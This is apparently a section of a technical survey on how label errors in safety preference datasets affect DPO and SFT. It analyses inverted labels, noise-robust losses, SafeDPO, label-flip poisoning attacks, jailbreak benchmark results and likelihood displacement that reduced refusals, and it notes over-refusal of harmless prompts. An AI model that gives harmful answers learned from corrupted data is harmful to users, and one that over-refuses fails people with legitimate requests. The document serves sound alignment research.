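BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF contain both absolute and relative safety judgements. The safe/unsafe label applies to one response on its own, while the harmlessness ranking shows only which of two responses is safer. For example, one PKU-SafeRLHF prompt asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend targeted phishing emails and explain how they work. Annotators labelled both as unsafe and severe, and ranked the second as safer. A preference pair built from that ranking without the safety labels would therefore present an unsafe response as the "chosen" one.

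Two safety labels allow four kinds of pair, and DPO and SFT learn different things from them:

| Chosen / rejected | What DPO learns | What SFT on the chosen response learns |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe | To favour the safe response over the unsafe one | To give a safe response |
| Safe / safe | To favour one safe response over another | To give a safe response |
| Unsafe / unsafe | To favour the less harmful of two harmful responses | To give a harmful response |
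| Unsafe / safe (inverted) | To favour the harmful response over the safe one | To give a harmful response |

Since SFT ignores the rejected response, a pair of two safe responses is as useful to it as a pair with a clear contrast.

DPO trains a model on the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response. If both are safe, the model learns whatever made the annotator prefer one, perhaps length or politeness, and becomes less likely to produce the other, although nothing is wrong with it. If the rejected response is a refusal, the model becomes less likely to refuse. If both responses are unsafe, the model gets no example of acceptable behaviour, but the harm is less certain than with SFT because DPO doesn't necessarily make either response more likely. The effect also depends on how similar the two responses are, as a later section explains.

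A preference pair with reversed safety labels trains a model to prefer the more harmful response. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) deliberately swapped the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to train harmful models with DPO. They compared the resulting weight changes with those from the correct labels, using cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions. It ranged from −0.47 to −0.68 across three models, so the swapped labels moved the weights in a broadly opposite direction.

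### How many pairs contrast safe with unsafe

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. To get pairs with a clear contrast, they kept only those with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (about 12%) met the criterion, and the researchers published these as a new dataset, PiKacHHU.

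Kumar and colleagues call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted", but their own figures do not support that description. A rejected pair has an unsafe chosen response, a safe rejected response, or both. Adding the shares of the first two faults counts inverted pairs twice, so the share of inverted pairs is the sum of the two faults and the kept pairs, minus 100%. For PKU-SafeRLHF that is 82.2 + 2.1 + 16.0 − 100 = 0.3%. The same arithmetic gives the other shares:

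| Chosen / rejected, according to the judge | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe / safe (inverted) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Inverted pairs are rare, with fewer than 200 in the PKU-SafeRLHF sample and about 900 in the HH-RLHF sample. The cleaning mostly removed pairs with no contrast between safe and unsafe responses. In the pairs removed from PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses were usually harmful, and in those removed from HH-RLHF, both were usually harmless. The ranking in such a pair may be correct, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

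#### Helpfulness comparisons in the HH-RLHF sample

Much of the HH-RLHF result probably comes from comparisons that were not about safety. Bai and colleagues describe about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, counting every turn of every conversation. The sample has 49,388 pairs, so at least 5,000 of them must come from the helpfulness set. The true number is probably much higher, because a typical conversation had about four comparisons, which suggests that only around 11,000 of the harmlessness comparisons were first turns. On that estimate, more than three quarters of the sample consists of ordinary requests for help, where one would expect both responses to be safe.

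In HH-RLHF, the "rejected" response is the less helpful one in the helpfulness set and the less safe one in the harmlessness set, where workers looked for the more harmful response. Kumar and colleagues are therefore right only about the helpfulness set when they say that "rejected" means less helpful rather than less safe.

Not every comparison in HH-RLHF is a safety label. Its helpfulness and harmlessness sets can favor conflicting behavior, and Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model can still learn from both because the prompts differ. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that models trained on both sets were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness alone.

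#### The judge's policy and PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels

The 82.2% figure for PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to explain. The judge found about 90% of all responses, chosen and rejected, unsafe. Ji and colleagues tested several moderation tools against PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, and the precision, recall and false-alarm rates they report imply that only 45–50% of those test answers were labelled "unsafe". The difference in categories doesn't explain this gap. The judge's policy covered only dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, while PKU-SafeRLHF's 19 categories also include copyright, environmental damage and animal abuse, so its annotators should, if anything, have marked more responses unsafe than the judge did.

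The mix of test answers may have differed from that of the 43,452 pairs, or the judge may have read "dangerous content" very broadly. Tools do differ in what they flag as unsafe. Llama Guard 2 flagged 87% of the answers that PKU-SafeRLHF labels unsafe, while OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 5%. Comparing GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the dataset's own safety labels, response by response, would show which explanation is right. Kumar and colleagues report no such comparison, so the 82.2% figure, which comes from one judge and one sample, does not establish an error rate for the dataset.

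Two human annotators checked the judge on 200 answers that models gave to safety benchmarks. The judge's labels matched theirs on 93% of the answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had rated as safe an answer that the humans considered unsafe. If it makes the same mistake on dataset responses, some of the chosen responses in PiKacHHU are unsafe.

#### Whether the cleaning helped

Kumar and colleagues used the cleaned pairs in all their main experiments to test a way of ordering training data by difficulty. They did not train a model on the uncleaned PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF data, so the benefit of the cleaning remains unmeasured.

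The nearest comparison uses a second set of 45,175 pairs, which the researchers built by matching answers labelled safe in BeaverTails with answers labelled unsafe. They trained models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. After ordinary DPO on the BeaverTails pairs, a Llama-3 model gave harmful answers to 72.2% of requests, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 22.2% after DPO on PiKacHHU, which is about a quarter of the size. For a Qwen3 model, the rates were 58.5% and 38.1%. The researchers suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, but the set covered only 4,617 prompts, each reused in about ten pairs, so narrower coverage could also explain the gap.

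### Adding absolute labels to preference training

A dataset with both kinds of label allows another approach, which is to keep the rankings and tell the training algorithm which responses are safe. BeaverTails came with an early version of this. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model, a reward model in reverse that gives higher scores $C$ to more harmful answers, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_s)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y)\,C(x,y)\big)\big].$$

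Here $y_h$ is the more harmful of two answers, $y_s$ is the safer one, and $s(y)$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains only the ranking. The second pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. On unseen BeaverTails data, the model scored 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74.4% of pairs correctly.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, bring the absolute label into DPO itself, without a separate cost model. They start from an ideal in which the model gives the most helpful answer it can but never an unsafe one. To express this, they set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity and leave the reward of safe responses unchanged. If $r_c$ is this altered reward, the best model is

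$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential is zero for an unsafe response, so the best model never gives one. The proof assumes that the reference model has at least some minimum chance of giving a safe response to every prompt.

The altered reward also determines how to treat each pair. SafeDPO starts with pairs that annotators ranked for helpfulness and applies three rules:

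- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

If annotators found a forged doctor's note more helpful than an offer to draft an honest request for leave, SafeDPO would still make the honest offer the chosen response. It would not train on a pair in which both responses were forged notes.

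The method also adds a safety margin $\Delta$ to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-(h_l-h_w)\Delta\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. When a safe response faces an unsafe one, the gap between their implicit rewards must be larger by $\Delta$ to reach the same loss. Between two safe responses, the margin disappears and the model learns only which is more helpful.

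Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with three ordinary versions of DPO, using a 7-billion-parameter model and about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They counted an answer as harmless if a cost model scored it zero or less. They scaled helpfulness so that the starting model scores 0 and a model trained by DPO on helpfulness labels, without a margin, scores 10.

| Training | Harmless answers, no margin | Harmless answers, margin of 10 | Helpfulness, margin of 10 |
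|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 51.6% | 9.18 |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 50.5% | 62.1% | 8.82 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 93.9% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | 97.2% | 4.86 |

The second row shows the limits of filtering. Removing pairs with an unsafe chosen response also removes the cases in which a harmful answer looked more helpful than a safe one. SafeDPO keeps those pairs but reverses the preference, which trains the model to prefer the safe answer. This experiment did not test PiKacHHU's stricter filter, which also removes pairs of two safe responses.

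The researchers attribute most of SafeDPO's safety to removing or swapping pairs rather than to the margin. Their results support this for models trained on helpfulness labels, which stayed far less safe than SafeDPO even with the margin. The case is weaker for models trained on harmlessness labels, where the margin alone cut harmful answers from 23.2% to 6.1%, close to SafeDPO's 2.8%. But the margin also relies on safe/unsafe labels, so both approaches support using absolute labels alongside relative ones.

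Liang and colleagues tested a simpler rule that also puts safety first. It ranks responses by helpfulness when both are safe and by harmlessness otherwise. This matches how SafeDPO treats pairs, except that the simpler rule keeps pairs with two unsafe responses and has no margin. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored −0.45 for harmlessness, on the unsafe side of zero, while a SafeDPO model of the same size scored 6.44 when scored by the same cost model. The studies used different base models, training settings and test prompts, so the difference cannot be attributed to the unsafe pairs alone.

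The cost model and SafeDPO were both trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, so human ratings from outside the dataset are a useful check. Five annotators rated two answers to each of 100 test questions. They considered 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 43% for the starting model and 93.2% for Safe RLHF, a more complex method that trains separate reward and cost models. They found only 49.9% of SafeDPO's answers helpful, compared with 86.8% for the starting model, which often complied with harmful requests. SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal, three times the rate of a model trained with DPO on harmlessness labels.

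SafeDPO's guarantee of zero unsafe answers applies to the ideal solution, not to a model trained on a finite set of pairs. As with ordinary DPO, the loss can fall while probability moves to responses outside the pair. The method also relies heavily on the safe/unsafe labels. SafeDPO drops pairs in which both answers are labelled unsafe, but if annotators mistakenly mark one of two harmful answers as safe, it trains the model toward that answer with the full margin. At the start of training, a margin of 10 raises the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to almost 1. Such mistakes are likely, because BeaverTails annotators disagreed about the safe/unsafe label nearly one time in five.

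## What wrong labels do to training

DPO treats every label as correct, so a reversed label trains the model toward the less safe response. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and where they are in the dataset. Scattered errors weaken the model's learned preference for safer responses, but errors concentrated in one topic can teach it to prefer less safe responses on that topic.

### One reversed pair

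Let $m$ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the safer and the less safe response, which papers often call the margin:

$$m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_{\text{safe}})-\hat r_\theta(x,y_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

In the DPO gradient, a correctly labelled pair pushes this gap $m$ up with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and a reversed pair pushes it down with weight $\sigma(m)$. At the start of training the gap is zero and both weights are 0.5, so one reversed pair cancels one correct pair. Once the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 2, the correct pair has a weight of 0.12 and the reversed pair 0.88, so one reversed pair cancels about seven correct ones.

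The two weights always add up to 1, so reversing a label changes the pair's contribution by an amount that does not depend on the gap. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this property to design a defence for log-linear models, a simplified class in which the change doesn't depend on the model's parameters either. An attacker can choose flips whose effects add up in one direction, whereas random flips mostly shrink the correct signal. The defence removes or down-weights the pairs with the highest impact.

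### Scattered and concentrated errors

Suppose many annotators label the same comparison and a share $e$ of them get it wrong at random. The gap stops moving when the two pushes balance:

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m)=e\,\sigma(m)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m^*=\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

The best-fitting gap is 2.20 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 1.39 at 20% and 0.41 at 40%. With no errors, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no best value. Random errors below 50% therefore weaken the preference for the safer response but do not reverse it.

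Even a reduced preference can matter in realignment, because DPO measures the gap relative to the reference model. The final balance between the two responses is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{unsafe}}\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{unsafe}}\mid x)}+\frac{m}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference is a damaged model that gives the forged note a log-probability 15 units higher than the honest offer, and $\beta=0.1$. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the best fit to the data shifts the gap by 22 units toward the honest offer, which becomes the more likely response. With 20% wrong, the shift is only 13.9 units, and the forged note remains slightly more likely. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the share of wrong labels at which this happens, so 20% is not a general threshold.

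A large gap in training doesn't prove that a model will behave safely either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO. One of them reached near-perfect training metrics, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong prior tendency to comply, which is the first term on the right of the formula above.

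Errors are more serious when they are concentrated on one topic. If annotators invert 70% of the labels on a topic, perhaps because they misread a guideline, the best-fitting gap for that topic is $\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$. The model learns to prefer the unsafe answer, and more labels of the same kind make that result more certain. The problem can be hard to see in the error rate for the whole dataset. If the topic supplies 5% of the pairs and 10% of the remaining labels are wrong, the overall rate is 13%.

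This calculation simplifies real training, because most datasets label each comparison only once or a few times. Errors then average out only to the extent that the model treats similar comparisons alike, and a large model trained for long enough may memorise individual wrong labels. Some disagreements between annotators are also not errors, as a later section explains.

### Correcting for one error rate

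Two variants of DPO build an assumed error rate into the loss. Write $\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=(1-e)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)+e\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead and rescale the result:

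$$\mathcal L_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)-e\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}.$$

Both losses assume that every label has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, whatever the prompt and responses contain. Conservative DPO uses $e$ to limit confidence, so even on perfectly clean labels the gap would stop growing at $\log((1-e)/e)$. Robust DPO is meant to recover the result of training on clean labels. If $e$ is the true error rate and is below one half, the robust loss averaged over the random errors equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. When $e$ is one half, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

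Conservative DPO subtracts $e$ from every pair's weight in the gradient, while robust DPO adds $e/(1-2e)$. At an assumed error rate of 10%, the weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.4 under the conservative loss and rises to 0.625 under the robust one. Robust DPO therefore moves the model further in the wrong direction on a reversed pair, but it gains more from the correct pairs, which are the majority. It also needs more data. In the log-linear analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples as ordinary DPO on clean labels, which is 1.6 times at 10% and 25 times at 40%.

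Nobody knows the true rate in a real dataset, so users must guess it or tune it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% as the range that covers most annotation noise. A single number from that range cannot repair a topic whose labels are mostly inverted. If $\eta$ is the true share of wrong labels on a topic, setting the average push to zero gives a best-fitting gap of $\log((1-q)/q)$, where

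$$q_{\text{DPO}}=\eta,\qquad q_{\text{cons}}=\eta+e-2\eta e,\qquad q_{\text{rob}}=\frac{\eta-e}{1-2e}.$$

For the dataset described above, with $e$ set to the correct overall rate of 13%, the gaps are:

| Loss | Most topics (10% wrong) | Inverted topic (70% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2.20 | −0.85 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.36 | −0.61 |
| Robust DPO | No upper limit | −1.21 |

Conservative DPO weakens the preferences a model learns from both correct and wrong labels. Robust DPO strengthens both, so on a topic whose labels are inverted, the model prefers the unsafe answer more than it would under ordinary DPO. As long as the assumed rate of wrong labels is below one half, neither method changes which answer the model prefers.

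### Adding errors to safety labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on safety benchmarks in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They reduced PKU-SafeRLHF's severity labels for single responses to two classes and flipped 20% of them. They trained reward models on the corrupted labels and used each one to train a chat model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Unlike in DPO on preference pairs, the wrong labels affect the chat model only through the reward model's scores.

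Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts. It uses optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Optimal transport normally has to match every example, but SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share, so it can leave out examples whose labels conflict with those of their neighbours. A reward model trained the ordinary way explained 64.2% of the variation in clean test labels, while one trained with SelectiveRM explained 77.2%.

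The gains were smaller in the chat models. The table shows the percentage of answers that a DeepSeek-V3 judge rated safe on three sets of jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 72.7 | 74.5 | 95.3 | 96.5 |
| FFT | 21.7 | 26.8 | 78.4 | 82.0 |
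| DAN | 65.8 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

SelectiveRM did better in all six comparisons, but the HarmBench set had 2,000 prompts, so each Qwen score there has a sampling error of about one point. A larger problem is that Pan and colleagues did not train a control chat model using a reward model learned from the uncorrupted labels. The experiment therefore shows that one way of handling wrong labels works better than another, but not how much the wrong labels reduced safety.

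The method also depends on errors looking unusual. The paper acknowledges that noise that imitates a systematic pattern could defeat it. If 70% of the labels on a topic are inverted, most of each example's neighbours have inverted labels, so the correct labels look unusual.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

A method can also keep every pair and trust some more than others. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, estimate that trust from the model's own internal activity. They train a simple linear classifier on each layer to separate safer from less safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, then combine the classifiers into one score $R$. The confidence in a pair is

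$$\gamma=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)]\big),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply confidence responds to a difference in scores. This value sets the target in the conservative loss, so training on a pair stops when the model's preference probability reaches $\gamma$. At one point the paper equates $\gamma$ with the error rate $e$, which would reverse confident labels, but its gradient formula uses $\gamma=1-e$, which is evidently the intended meaning.

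A Llama-2-7B model trained with DPO on the original dataset gave unsafe answers 25.7% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks and two judges, compared with 21.4% with the new method. For Llama-2-13B, the difference was only about one percentage point. For Qwen2.5-7B, the six scores average 10.8% with DPO and 7.2% with the new method, although the paper's table gives the new method's average as 5.9%.

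Confidence weighting explains only part of the improvement. Deng and colleagues also replaced the original responses with new ones sampled from the model and ranked by the classifiers. Ordinary DPO on these new pairs, without the weighting, lowered the rate for Llama-2-7B to 22.8%. Weighting lowered it by another 1.4 points on average, but raised it on one of the three benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer.

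The experiment added no wrong labels, so it can't show how well the confidence score detects them. Because the classifiers learn from the same dataset, they would probably learn its systematic errors too. If the labels on one topic were inverted, the classifiers would probably give those wrong labels high confidence.

People can also supply information about confidence. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, and uses them to set a different margin for each pair, so that a close call needs a smaller reward gap than a clear one. The paper also tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping 10%, 30% and 50% of them at random for a Llama-3.2-3B model. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, both versions of the method had lower win rates.

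An error in the preference label trains the model toward the worse response, while an error in the margin label mainly changes how strongly the pair affects training. A reversed pair with a large margin gets more weight than it would in ordinary DPO, so margin annotation helps most if annotators are unsure about the pairs they get wrong and so give them small margins. It would not help if annotators misread a guideline, because they can then be confident in their mistakes.

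### Flipping preference pairs

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, trained two small models on it and tested them on clean data. The win rate of ordinary DPO, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, fell markedly as the share of reversed labels rose. Conservative, robust and similar losses reduced the decline, but performance still fell under heavy noise.

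The method most resistant to wrong labels was a version of ShaPO, the paper's own technique, which makes safety behaviour less sensitive to small changes in the weights. This version also uses scores from a separate model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's original labels. Part of its advantage therefore comes from uncorrupted labels, which a developer with only a faulty dataset would not have.

In the results on the original labels, stronger training could be mistaken for resistance to noise. On Llama-3-8B, one judge rated 26.6% of answers unsafe after ordinary DPO, 37.9% after conservative DPO and 6.6% after robust DPO. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-7B. PKU-SafeRLHF may contain enough natural errors for the robust correction to help. But robust DPO also gives every pair the largest gradient weight and conservative DPO the smallest, and all three methods used the same learning rate. A fair test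 would tune the learning rate and training time separately for each loss.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 32.2% to 70.6%, probably because so many of PKU-SafeRLHF's chosen responses are unsafe. DPO lowered the rate from 32.2% to 20.6%.

#### Errors that follow a pattern

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested errors concentrated in particular kinds of general preference pairs, much as a misunderstood guideline would concentrate errors in particular topics. They scored each pair with a formula based on features such as response length, and reversed the labels of every pair that scored above a threshold. The table shows how often a Pythia-1B model ranked clean test pairs correctly after training on HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses differ sharply.

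| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Ordinary DPO lost roughly one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point of labels reversed. The calculation for an inverted topic predicts this pattern, which a model would produce if it learned the affected kinds of pair backwards and the rest correctly. Robust DPO helped at 10% and 20% but was the worst of the four methods at 40%. In an early test, however, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of labels at random in a task of writing positive film reviews, and robust DPO matched training on clean data, as expected under its assumptions.

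Reversed labels harmed the model's responses more than its ranking accuracy suggested. With 10% of labels reversed, a model trained with ordinary DPO still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its win rate against the supervised starting model fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the win rate fell only from 67.0% to 60.1%, and it was 64.4% with 40% of labels reversed. The damage from a given error rate therefore varies greatly between datasets.

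FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, replaces the single rate with an estimate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{FA}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the preference as labelled. If the estimate exceeds one half, the gradient changes direction and the method trains on the opposite label. Neither global correction can do this for one topic while leaving the others alone.

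$\varepsilon_x$ is hard to estimate because replacing it with $1-\varepsilon_x$ and $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the loss unchanged. The labels on one topic could therefore come from annotators who truly favoured the safe answer and erred 70% of the time, or from annotators who favoured the unsafe one and erred 30% of the time. To distinguish these cases, FA-DPO relies on what the model learns early in training, before it fits the errors, and on features of the pair. In one setting with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 85.0% when the researchers omitted an initial stage for training the error estimator.

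The test also suited the method, because the researchers chose which labels to reverse partly by length, and the estimator used length too. Mistakes about a type of harm may have no such visible marker. Carefully checking a small set of labels from each topic would be a more reliable way to find topics whose labels are reversed.

### Errors during realignment

None of these experiments added label errors while restoring safety to a model damaged by fine-tuning after alignment. They mostly studied initial alignment, starting from base models or models with only general supervised training. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) comes closest, since it used DPO with harmlessness labels from a biased AI judge on models whose safeguards had already been removed. Zhang and colleagues reversed labels to damage their models, but not while repairing them.

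Results from first alignment may not carry over to realignment. Guo and colleagues found that a damaged model often keeps much of its ability to refuse. A modest number of correct pairs might therefore outweigh some wrong ones. But DPO has to overcome the damaged model's preference for complying, and scattered labeling errors limit how far it can move that preference.

Small datasets add another risk, because random errors may not average out. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a set of ten pairs has a 12% chance of containing at least four wrong labels. In a set of 1,000 pairs, chance alone would almost never make 40% of the labels wrong.

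A direct test would realign three copies of the same damaged model, one with clean pairs, one with some pairs reversed at random, and one with the same number of reversals confined to one type of harm. It would need separate safety results for each type of harm. If the affected type made up 5% of the test requests, a model could go from refusing all of them to answering all of them while its overall attack success rate rose by only five percentage points.

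## How the two responses in a pair should differ

Training on a correctly labelled pair can still make a model less safe, because DPO trains the model on any difference between the two responses. Two refusals hardly differ in safety, and training on such pairs can make a model refuse less. Responses by different writers differ in style as well as safety, and the model may learn the style.

### Responses that are too alike

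DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen response less likely, as in the earlier example of the doctor's note. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses from its starting value, even though training lowers the loss. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as a reworded refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

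They produced the catastrophic kind in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model responded with a single token of agreement or disagreement, such as "Yes" or "Never". After brief SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over the ten runs.

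| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable rises among tokens with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

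The chosen token lost probability in every case, so the size of the drop does not distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones. When "Yes" was preferred over "No", the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". When "No" was preferred over "Never", much of it went to "Yes", which was not in the pair.

The explanation lies in how a model scores its next token. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and gives each token $z$ a score equal to the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. Training on a one-token pair pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. The log-probability of any other token then changes in proportion to

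$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle,$$

plus an amount that is the same for all of them.

Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how affirmative the word is, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. The difference between No and Never is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training pushes the hidden state in the affirmative direction. One step of size 1 adds 1 to the score of Yes and subtracts 1 from No and 2 from Never. No rises relative to Never, as the label requires, but Yes rises relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps the chosen token. But subtracting one response from a similar one always cancels what they share, including the refusal when both responses refuse.

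For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2=-\langle H_w,\;H_w-H_l\rangle.$$

A higher score means the responses are more similar, and the theory predicts that the probability of the chosen one will fall more. The second form of the score shows the same cancellation as the toy case. If the two sums are nearly equal, their difference has little in common with the chosen response, so the score is close to zero. If they point in different directions, the score is strongly negative.

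The derivation simplifies by treating hidden states as freely adjustable and by setting to 1 a group of coefficients that can range from −2 to 2 but are mostly positive in practice. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the score on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. In every model tested, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell further as the score increased, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The groups were all the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

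Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Two responses can therefore be worded differently and still be too similar in the model's hidden states. Detecting this requires a calculation with those hidden states, and the result can differ between models.

The raw score also depends on length. Hidden states nearly always have positive inner products with one another (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. Safety data often pairs a short refusal with a long harmful answer, and the raw score could flag such a pair as a problem even though the two responses clearly differ. The researchers corrected the score for length when they filtered safety data.

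### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues started their safety experiment from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both or neither were refusals, a general reward model selected the chosen response.

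Because the models usually refused, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, which suggests that how the reward model ranked refusals was not the cause.

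Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained models only on pairs in which both responses complied, as they did with pairs of two refusals. According to the researchers' theory, a response's probability also falls more if it is the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another. Models tend to reuse stock refusals, so this probably happens often when a dataset contains many pairs of refusals.

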